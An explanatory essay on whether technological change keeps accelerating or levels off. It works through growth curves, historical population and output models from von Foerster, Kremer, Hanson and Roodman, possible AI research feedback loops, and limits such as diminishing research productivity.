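# Does technological change keep accelerating or settle into a stable regime? The evidence and what it means for planning

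## What do exponential growth, faster-than-exponential growth and levelling off mean?

Technological change is the invention, improvement and spread of tools and methods. Over human history it has sped up. The world economy doubled in size between 2000 and 2019, while its early doublings must have taken millennia, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). People disagree about what comes next. Technology may keep improving by a steady percentage each year, that percentage may keep rising, or improvement may slow and stop. The disagreement matters a great deal for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now do part of the work of building better ones.

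Governments already plan around these possibilities. In the UK, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) groups five imagined futures by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, and gives no odds for any of them. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, puts rough dates on a similar set. Its projections start from AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. On data up to October 2025, the time horizon in software engineering was doubling about every seven months. If that pace holds, the paper's most advanced scenario, with AI at or above human level in most respects, arrives in 2037. If each doubling comes 3% faster than the last, the date is 2034; at 10% it is 2030, and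 at 30% it is 2027. The paper calls these projections illustrative and the 10% figure fairly arbitrary. Still, the four cases share the same starting point and recent pace and differ only in how much faster each doubling comes, yet their dates span ten years. A ministry deciding on a power station or a school curriculum would want to know which case it is in.

### The curves and their equations

The curves differ in how the speed of growth depends on the amount already there. Let A be the quantity, such as people, money or a measure of AI ability, and let A₀ be its starting value. Let t be time, dA/dt the speed at which A changes, and k a constant that sets the pace.

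In **linear growth**, a quantity A increases at a constant rate, dA/dt = k, so A = A₀ + kt. If someone puts the same sum under the mattress every month, their savings grow this way, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

**Exponential growth** is growth at a constant percentage rate. The quantity A grows at a speed proportional to its size, dA/dt = kA, so A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting amount. Every doubling takes the same time, ln 2 divided by k, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, an introductory post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives the examples of a bank account that earns 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows at 3%, which doubles in about 23. Exponential growth can be slow, as it is in the bank account, although in everyday speech "exponential" tends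 to mean "very fast". The average doubling time over a period is the time elapsed divided by the number of doublings. A quantity that rises eightfold in six years has doubled three times, so its doubling time averaged two years.

In **superexponential growth**, the percentage rate keeps rising, so doublings get shorter. An account grows this way if its interest rate is 1% in the first year, 2% in the second, 3% in the third and so on. Its balance A roughly follows dA/dt = btA, with b = 0.01 and t in years, which gives A = A₀e^(bt²/2). The balance doubles in about 12 years, then in about 5 more, then in about 4. It is always finite, however long the account runs.

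**Hyperbolic growth** is a kind of superexponential growth whose formula reaches infinity at a definite date. The growth rate rises with the quantity, as it would if a larger economy had more people to invent things and therefore grew by a larger percentage. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the family of equations dA/dt = kA^r, which covers most of the curves so far. Growth is linear when r = 0, exponential when r = 1, and hyperbolic when r is above 1. With r = 2, for example, doubling A quadruples the speed at which it grows. The easiest way to solve this equation is to follow the reciprocal, 1/A, which falls in a straight line: 1/A = 1/A₀ − kt, so A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t). The reciprocal reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), when A becomes infinite, and that date is the finite-time singularity. Other superexponential curves, including the interest-rate example and the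 double exponential (an exponential of an exponential), have no such date.

An everyday example of a hyperbola is the speed needed by a driver who has two hours to cover 100 kilometres but does not set off. To arrive on time, the driver would have to average 50 kilometres an hour at first, 100 after one hour, 200 after an hour and a half and 400 after an hour and three-quarters. At two hours the formula gives infinity, which means the driver can no longer arrive on time.

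A **logistic curve**, or S-curve, starts out exponential, slows after a midpoint and flattens towards a ceiling K. Its rate equation, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), multiplies the exponential rate kA by a factor that falls to zero as A approaches K. The solution is A = K/(1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt)). With a ceiling of 100, the percentage growth rate is 99% of its full value when A is 1, half of it when A is 50, and zero when A is 100. An infection in a closed town follows roughly this path. Cases multiply freely while almost everyone is still susceptible, then level off as fewer people are left to infect.

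### The same first year, three different futures

The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and first double after about a year. The exponential is 2^t, where t is in years, and the hyperbola is 1/(1 − t/2). The logistic has a ceiling of 100 and is 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−t)).

| Years from start | Exponential | Hyperbola | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
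| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.78 |
| 1.75 | 3.36 | 8 | 3.29 |
| 1.9 | 3.73 | 20 | 3.63 |
| 2 | 4 | infinite | 3.88 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 13.9 |
| 7 | 128 | – | 56.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | – | 91.2 |

During the first year the hyperbola is, if anything, the slowest of the three. Its next doubling takes half a year and the one after that a quarter, and it doubles infinitely many times before year 2. The logistic is only 3% below the exponential at year 2 and 13% below it at year 4, but by year 7 it is less than half as high.

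Suppose a planner needs to know when the quantity will pass 50. The hyperbola passes it just before year 2, the exponential after about 5.6 years and the logistic after about 6.6. For a level of 200, the hyperbola still passes it just before year 2 and the exponential after about 7.6 years, but the logistic never reaches it.

### Infinity in a formula

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a physical quantity to become infinite. He takes them to assume that the formula will stop matching reality at some point before the singularity. The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for Princeton CITP as a sceptic about runaway machine intelligence, knew of no theoretical basis for a literal singularity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that frictions in finite systems typically bring growth rates down long before the singularity,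 producing an S-curve. The best-known cautionary example is Heinz von Foerster's 1960 formula for world population, which gave an infinite population in November 2026.

A singularity in a formula therefore marks a date by which the formula must have failed, but does not show what replaces it. The formula may still be useful for earlier dates. The hyperbola in the table passes 200 about four days before year 2, so a real process could follow it through a two-hundredfold increase and leave it only in the final week. Ord makes a similar point about AI, that a hyperbola might fit for a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities. We need evidence to tell whether any real process follows a hyperbola, because the singularity alone does not settle the question.

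Popular writing about "the Singularity" adds some confusion. Genewein and colleagues note that people commonly use the word for the outcome of any very rapid AI take-off, including exponential ones, which have no mathematical singularity.

### Two meanings of a stable regime

When someone predicts that technological change will "settle into a stable regime", they may mean that either the level of technology or its growth rate will become stable. A stable level means that progress has more or less stopped, as at the top of a logistic curve, whereas a stable growth rate means that technology keeps improving by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth.

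Ord separates the limits that would produce each outcome. A ceiling on capability flattens the curve, and it can do so to superexponential growth as well as to exponential growth. A cap on the percentage growth rate turns acceleration into a steady exponential. (A cap on the absolute speed would leave linear growth.) He then sketches a path for AI, which he finds quite plausible, that meets both of the main limits:

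- Capability at first grows exponentially, at the pace that human researchers can manage.
- As AI takes over more of the research, the growth rate climbs and growth is superexponential.
- The climb ends when the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes, cannot get any shorter. Capability is then growing exponentially again, only much faster.
- Eventually it nears a ceiling and levels off.

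This sketch is theoretical, and nobody has observed a system go through all the stages. It does show how people who seem to disagree can both be right, since one may be describing the second stage and the other the third or fourth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had earlier modelled economic history in a related way, as long periods of constant growth rate separated by transitions to faster growth. In his model, steady exponential growth is the normal state, and each acceleration leads to another period of it.

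A stable growth rate may still make planning difficult. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, even though its growth rate never rises. A budget, law or training course that assumes a fixed level of technology would be out of date almost at once.

### How to read a logarithmic axis

Most charts of long-run growth use a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor. On an ordinary axis, they represent equal additions, such as 10, 20 and 30. Roodman's chart of twelve thousand years of world output, for instance, puts 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion dollars equally far apart. A logarithmic axis has no zero, because repeatedly dividing a positive number by ten never reaches zero.

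Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year, so on this axis it rises the same distance every year and makes a straight line. A steeper line means a higher growth rate. The doubling time is how long the line takes to go from any value to twice that value.

On a logarithmic axis, a line that bends upwards shows superexponential growth. The hyperbola in the table takes a year to double, then half a year, then a quarter of a year, and so on until the line is vertical. A line that bends downwards shows a falling percentage growth rate, which does not necessarily mean that the yearly additions are shrinking or that a ceiling is near. Linear growth, for example, bends downwards forever on a logarithmic axis and has no ceiling. The logistic curve in the table adds the most per year at its midpoint of 50, where it is steepest on an ordinary axis, but its slope on a logarithmic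 axis has already fallen to half its starting value by then.

On a logarithmic scale, a stable regime appears as a horizontal line if the level is constant and as a sloping straight line if the growth rate is constant. Ord's path for AI would start as a gentle slope, curve upwards, straighten out at a steeper angle and finally level off. A badly chosen axis can hide any of these bends, so it helps to check the axis labels before interpreting the shape.

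### Transformative AI

Many forecasts that rest on these curves concern the arrival of transformative AI, which roughly means AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term in this sense comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

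The first industrial revolution brought a much larger change than many readers assume. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The transition after that revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. He wrote that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something far smaller.

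Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of three ways. First, AI could do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. Second, it could perform the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, in 2016, at about the cost of hiring people. Third, an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself be the main driver of such a transition. Karnofsky thought AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but neither strictly implies the other.

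Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence means an intellect far beyond people in virtually every field. Transformative AI is mostly a looser category, since a system could qualify by speeding up a few important sciences while remaining poor at much else. Its rough definition also depends on the effect on society rather than on what a system can do, so no benchmark score can show when it has arrived. A forecaster who extends a capability curve also has to judge how high it must go for AI to count as transformative, and how long the effects would take to follow.

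## Has human growth sped up and steadied before?

World population closely followed a hyperbola for most of two thousand years, then stopped following it within living memory. This is the best-documented case of growth that accelerated and then stopped accelerating.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They reasoned that in most species, crowding brings competition for food, so the growth rate falls as numbers rise and the population follows a logistic curve. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might cope better with hardship and grow faster. The researchers therefore modelled the growth rate as proportional to a power of the population, which they estimated from the data to be about 1.01. The growth rate is then almost exactly proportional to the population,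 which corresponds to the hyperbola with r = 2 in Ord's family of equations.

Their formula for the population N in calendar year t was:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The bracket is the number of years left before the population becomes infinite, and each time that number halves, the population roughly doubles. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and they chose Friday 13 November 2026, though their margin of error was five and a half years either way. Roodman takes the choice of day as a joke, but the fit was serious. The curve typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7%, and they calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date of infinite population to within 30 years from the evidence of his own time.

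About 8.3 billion people were alive when the day came. The table compares the formula with actual counts. The counts up to 1990 are from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), which lists United Nations (UN) figures up to 1980 and a US Census Bureau figure for 1990. The counts for 2000 and 2020 are from the UN's 2024 estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Count (billions) | Count against formula |
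|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% above |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 13% above |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% above |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 10% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |

The UN's 2024 projections have world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, a level that the formula passed in about 2009.

### Growth rate and level give different dates

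The essayist Scott Alexander dates the end of hyperbolic population growth to 1960. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates population's fall below the hyperbolic formula to around 1993, but Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994. Most of this disagreement disappears once we separate the population's growth rate from its size.

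According to Roodman, the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, instead of rising to infinity. The formula gives average growth of 1.60% in the 1960s, 1.92% in the 1970s and 2.38% in the 1980s, while the counts give 2.02%, 1.86% and 1.81%. Growth therefore stopped accelerating in the late 1960s and fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s.

The slowdown took much longer to show in the population level. Population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1950s and 1960s, putting it 13% ahead, and slower growth did not erase that lead until about 1994. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, and he was right about the level. Anyone who watched only the level would have missed the slowdown for a quarter of a century after the growth rate began to fall.

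Even the growth rates were ambiguous at first. With data up to 1990, Kremer found a break around 1960 when he weighted all periods equally, but little evidence of one at 1970 when he gave longer periods more weight because their growth rates vary less by chance.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that larger populations grow faster but gave no economic explanation. Kremer's explanation was that more people produce more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people.

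He starts with output, Y = Ap^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Income per person is Y/p, or Ap^(α−1), which falls as population grows unless technology improves.

The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When income is above a certain low level, more children survive and population grows. Below that level, population shrinks. Income therefore keeps returning to the same level, and better technology raises population rather than income. If income stays fixed, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With α at two-thirds, which Kremer thought reasonable, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

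Finally, each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An idea is also nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it without using it up, so one inventor's better plough can help every farmer. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, gp, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the pieces together gives:

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

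Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so technology improves twice as fast and population grows at twice the rate. This mechanism produces von Foerster's hyperbola.

Kremer tested the equation on 37 periods since 1 million BC and found that annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. He also used a natural experiment from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World. If more people mean more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By about 1500, the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania had about the same density as Australia, and its people lacked even the boomerang. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. If size made no difference, there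 would be only a one in 24 chance that the four regions that still had people would rank in order of size for technology.

That is suggestive, but four or five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate. Kremer's equation fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. When he set it to match the Old World, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimated figure.

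### World output: a few jumps or one curve?

From about 1800, population is a poorer guide to technology because incomes began to rise too, so researchers use gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. De Long (1998) estimated it back to 1 million BC by combining population figures with estimates of income per person.

Hanson used this series, with newer figures for the earliest population, to fit the sequence of steady exponential modes mentioned earlier. His preferred version has three modes.

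| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode grows more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson calculated that if the next jump were as large as an earlier one, the doubling time would be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The final version of the paper, Hanson (2000), gives the doubling time in days. His estimates of when the jump would happen were much less precise, ranging from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120, depending on what he assumed would stay the same from one mode to the next.

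The modes fitted Hanson's data better than a hyperbola did, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%, although they also had more adjustable parameters. He estimated a doubling time of 6.3 years for the industrial mode, while the world economy was then doubling roughly every 15 years. He explained the gap by saying that the world was midway through a slow transition from farming to industry. Growth since then is a harder test. His equation implied a doubling about every 12.5 years by 2020, when farming and industry were to carry equal weight, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. The idea of modes may still be right, but his prediction of such a fast next mode depended on his estimate of the industrial growth rate.

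Roodman instead fitted a single curve to data from 10,000 BC to 2019. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), models the growth rate of world output y as roughly sy^B + δ plus a random shock, where s sets the pace and δ covers steady influences such as wear and tear. Growth is hyperbolic if B, which equals Ord's r minus 1, is positive. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling the economy raises the size-dependent part of the growth rate by about 46%.

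The random shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Their effects persist, because an economy shrunk by a plague also grows more slowly afterwards. When Roodman simulated history many times from 10,000 BC, output became infinite by 3000 BC in one run and had still not done so by AD 5000 in others. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. In simulations starting from actual output in 2019, however, the median date for it was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it would never happen was about 1 in 10^69.

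Such a tiny probability holds only if the equation is correct, and his own check suggests that it is not. He refitted the model to the data before a given date, simulated the next period and compared real output with the simulations. If the model were correct, real output would fall evenly across the simulated range. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four values since 1990 were low. Growth in the 19th century was faster than the earlier trend implied, while recent growth has been slower and steadier. The smooth version of his curve rises from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, which would take growth of about 11% a year. Between 2000 and 2019, world output grew by less than 4% a year.

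Roodman reads the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could either grow explosively or collapse. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, his model produced a collapse instead of explosive growth.

### The ancient numbers may not show acceleration at all

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all find that growth sped up over thousands of years, but their findings are not independent. Kremer relied mainly on a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the years between 10,000 BC and 1900. De Long built on Kremer's figures, and Hanson built on De Long's. Angus Maddison's estimates of past output also rely heavily on the atlas for all dates before 1500, as What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out. Estimates of world output before 1800 add little to the evidence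 from population, because most people lived close to subsistence and output was roughly population times a fixed income. Roodman's series, for instance, begins with 4 million people at $400 each.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced these figures to their sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates between 10,000 BC and 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book. He also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used before, and the best-supported series were, if anything, slightly inconsistent with hyperbolic growth. He accepts that growth sped up greatly in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a one-off jump fits the data at least as well.

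Ancient population estimates are too uncertain to show whether growth sped up or slowed down before 1500. By Kremer's figures, population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rose from 0.037% a year in the earlier period to 0.061% in the later one. But if 255 million people were alive in the year 1, one and a half times Kremer's figure, average growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034%. Nobody knows the population of the year 1 well enough to choose between the two figures.

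A commenter on Garfinkel's post agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but disputed the implications. The commenter argued that a model with three separate growth rates should have to fit much better than a single accelerating curve to be preferred, because it has more numbers to adjust. After 1500, when the data are best, growth rose over several centuries, which a single jump describes poorly. The commenter added that the idea of distinct agricultural and industrial revolutions comes partly from the kind of historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts.

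The dispute is more about how growth sped up than whether it did. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the data a reasonable though ambiguous fit to the accelerating pattern, which his own argument about this century draws on. If growth follows a smooth hyperbola, a larger economy should by itself bring faster growth. If it comes in jumps, we have two or three past cases to learn from, and we can infer very little from them about when another would come. The evidence before 1500 cannot settle which is right, but the break in the 20th century is well established because governments were counting people by then.

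### Why the loop broke

Population stopped following the hyperbola because of the demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones as countries grow richer. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to UN figures that Roodman cites.

In the fuller version of his model, Kremer shows how acceleration can bring this about. Population cannot respond to better technology at once, since raising children takes time. While technology improved slowly, population kept up and income stayed near subsistence. As the number of inventors grew, technology eventually improved faster than population could follow, and income per person began to rise. At low incomes, extra money leads to more surviving children, but at higher incomes it leads to fewer. Economists have proposed that this happens because higher wages mean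 parents give up more income for time spent on children, women's earnings rise, and parents put more into each child's education. Past some level of income, population growth therefore falls, and better technology no longer leads to faster population growth.

Von Foerster and his colleagues expected that only deliberate control could stop population growth, and calculated that a stable population would need about half the birth rate of 1960. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK, but the population is still growing because death rates have fallen too.

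Human biology would have ended the hyperbolic growth soon afterwards anyway, because more food or money doesn't make children grow up faster. The formula implied that the population of 2000 would double within 14 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility patterns.

### Two per cent a year

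Growth in income per person then settled at a stable rate. According to Kremer, that rate rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year in the richest economies over the 19th century and did not keep rising. US income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) describes growth in the countries with the most advanced technology as constant for 150 years.

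A change to Kremer's equation for ideas, based on work by the economist Charles Jones, can explain both the acceleration and the steadying. It lets new ideas become harder to find:

dA/dt = gp^ψ A^φ

The parameter ψ measures how strongly more people raise the output of ideas. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain in technology takes more effort than the last, so with a fixed population the growth rate of technology would fall towards zero. It stays constant only if population keeps growing, and it equals ψn/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of population. Kremer found that ψ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5 would match the modern record, since population growth of 1% a year then gives technological growth of 2%. If income is held at subsistence, the same values again make the growth rate of population proportional to its size. The same rule for invention can therefore produce hyperbolic growth while extra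 output supports a larger population, and steady technological growth of 2% a year once extra output raises incomes instead.

US data weaken this explanation. Population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, as Roodman notes, but growth in income per person did not fall with it. A rising share of people working in research may have compensated, but that share cannot rise forever. Roodman finds no simple theory of why frontier growth has been so steady, so he does not rule out that the steady growth of the last two centuries is a temporary departure from acceleration or the start of a slowdown.

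Some evidence favours a slowdown. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, tends to grow linearly across countries and periods. Its percentage growth rate therefore falls. If this is right, steady 2% growth was never a law of technology, and income growth in the richest countries will decline unless other sources increasingly make up the difference.

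### Could AI restore the loop?

Alexander describes the old loop as a way of turning money into researchers. More output fed more people, and some of them had ideas. Since the demographic transition, extra output has mostly made people richer rather than more numerous. Machines such as tractors replaced much human labour, but they could not invent things. AI might be able to, and then money could buy more AI systems, which would do more research and produce more money. He suggests that this would bring back hyperbolic growth even if AI were not much smarter than people. Critics dispute the time axis of his chart, but this argument does not depend on the chart.

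AI now supplies new ideas. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The following month the company released about 700 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes both events and reports that by mid-August OpenAI's AI agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. AI systems also avoid the limit that childbirth and upbringing put on the human loop. So the missing link exists, at least in part, but these figures measure activity and not how much faster useful ideas arrive overall.

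More researchers are not enough if ideas get harder to find too quickly. Li and colleagues use an equation of the same form as the one above, with λ in place of ψ and β, the speed at which ideas get harder to find, in place of 1 − φ. They assume that AI does all the research and that the effective workforce grows in proportion to the technology, so the growth rate rises only if λ/β is above 1. The table compares their illustrative values for AI software with Kremer's for technology in general and an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that Roodman reports.

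| Values from | What they describe | λ | β | λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Technology over the long run | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Li and colleagues | AI software | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 |
| Bloom and colleagues | US productivity, 1930–2015 | 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 |

With the top two sets of values, Alexander's loop accelerates. With Bloom's, each round of extra research brings a smaller percentage gain than the last, and growth slows even though AI does all the work. For the economy as a whole, Bloom's figure deserves more weight than Kremer's because it rests on measured research effort, whereas Kremer chose his values to match two growth rates. But in Roodman's model, growth can still accelerate when ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom measured, if output also pays for more machines and more workers, or for AI that does their jobs. Replacing the broken link that Alexander identified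 would therefore bring back hyperbolic growth only if the returns to research are high enough or if AI takes over much more than research.

Time lags also matter. A child needs about two decades to become an inventor, while companies train new AI systems in months, so an AI loop could run far faster than the human one did. Putting each improvement to use would still take some time. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay of this kind, however short, prevents their model from reaching infinity at a finite date, although doublings still keep getting shorter if λ/β is above 1.

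## Does every fast-changing system eventually settle down?

World population stopped growing hyperbolically because people had fewer children, long before they ran out of room. Many people expect technology to slow down too, for a more general reason. Growth at a constant percentage rate repeatedly multiplies whatever a process needs by the same factor, and the supply of anything it might need is finite, so something must eventually run short, even if nobody can predict what.

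Technological change could slow because matter and energy run short, or because a particular technology has little room left to improve. It could also slow because there are too few researchers, if each advance takes more of them than the last, or because people and institutions can't absorb new technology fast enough. Some of these limits cap the level of technology, while others only lower its growth rate, and they could take effect thousands of years apart.

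### Two per cent a year for 8,200 years

Even modest growth reaches physical limits if it lasts long enough. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky imagines a world economy that grows by 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be roughly 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light, and he estimates that the galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

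Some readers objected that creativity could keep making life better without using more material. Karnofsky's reply, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, makes the extremely generous assumption that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, which adds only 116 years at that growth rate.) He asks why anyone would expect a trend that is a couple of centuries old to last for another hundred centuries, though he does not claim to have proved that such growth is impossible.

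The calculation limits remaining growth to a factor of 10^70, or about 230 doublings, but doesn't determine how long they take. Karnofsky points out that an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20. By Roodman's figures, the world economy doubled about 15 times between 10,000 BC and 2019. Energy might run short sooner. Karnofsky cites an estimate that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would need the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. These limits rule out endless growth but leave room for far more than has happened so far.

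### When a technology runs out

A single technology can stop improving much sooner. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the air speed record as the work of three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster.

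The speed record for jet aircraft rose from 976 kilometres an hour in 1945 to 3,332 in 1965, doubling about every 11 years. The Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, raised it to 3,530 in July 1976 and still holds it. If the earlier trend had continued, aircraft would have matched the speed of an orbiting satellite, about 28,000 kilometres an hour, by around 2000.

The top speed of jet aircraft levelled off after demand for faster ones ran out. Physical limits were not the reason, since spacecraft have carried people at orbital speed since 1961. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, flew at more than 7,200 kilometres an hour in 1967, but it does not count towards the jet record.

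### More researchers for the same progress

Other technologies keep improving steadily, but only because more and more people work on them. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

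They treat growth as a product:

percentage growth = research productivity × effective number of researchers

For chips, Bloom, Jones and colleagues assume that growth stayed at about 35% a year, or a doubling every two years. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip firms and their equipment suppliers by the wage of highly skilled workers. Their earlier working paper (2017) gives the details. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while growth stayed the same, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on whose spending is counted. It is 8-fold if each firm's spending is scaled by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and about 350-fold if only Intel and its rival AMD are counted.

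Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip has about 32 million times as many transistors, so the next doubling adds far more of them than the first did. Measured in transistors added, each researcher has become vastly more productive. Both descriptions are correct, but whether exponential growth can last depends on the percentage increase.

Bloom's figures imply that research productivity falls by about 0.2% for each 1% gain in the number of transistors (6.8 divided by 35 is about 0.2). If that relationship held and the number of chip researchers stopped rising, the growth rate of the number of transistors after t years would be 0.35/(1 + 0.068t). This rate would halve in about 15 years, so the number of transistors would take four years to double instead of two, and the rate would halve again about 30 years later. The number of transistors would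 keep rising without a ceiling, but by a smaller percentage each year.

### Two scientists for every dog

The number of researchers cannot outgrow the population forever. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made this point about science as a whole in 1963. Science had grown about a hundred-thousandfold in three centuries, according to the foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, a later edition of his book. He warned that another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*).

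In its review of his work, The New York Review of Books put trained scientific workers at about 2% of the labour force and research spending at about 2% of national output. A hundredfold increase would take both to 200%. Science had been doubling every 10 to 15 years, and at that rate the increase would take 66 to 100 years.

Price (1965) also explained in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* why the growth had been so regular. The average paper received one citation a year, and each new paper contained about 12 citations, so the literature grew by about 8% a year. He believed that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind this trend since about 1950, as literature, manpower and money neared saturation. In his model, the change from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times, however high the ceiling.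 He therefore expected a "virtual breakdown" 30 to 45 years after 1950.

The number of scientific papers published worldwide has kept growing. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases and found that total publications had grown by 5.08% a year since 1952, doubling every 14 years, compared with 3.78% a year between 1881 and 1952. An exponential curve fitted the whole record better than a logistic one. For the physical and technical sciences alone, a logistic curve fitted slightly better than a single exponential, but a series of exponentials with different rates fitted better than either. Price had foreseen some of this, because he expected developing countries to keep the world total growing while the leading countries slowed. He was right that the share of people who are scientists cannot pass 100%, but that limit was little help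 in predicting when the number of papers would stop growing.

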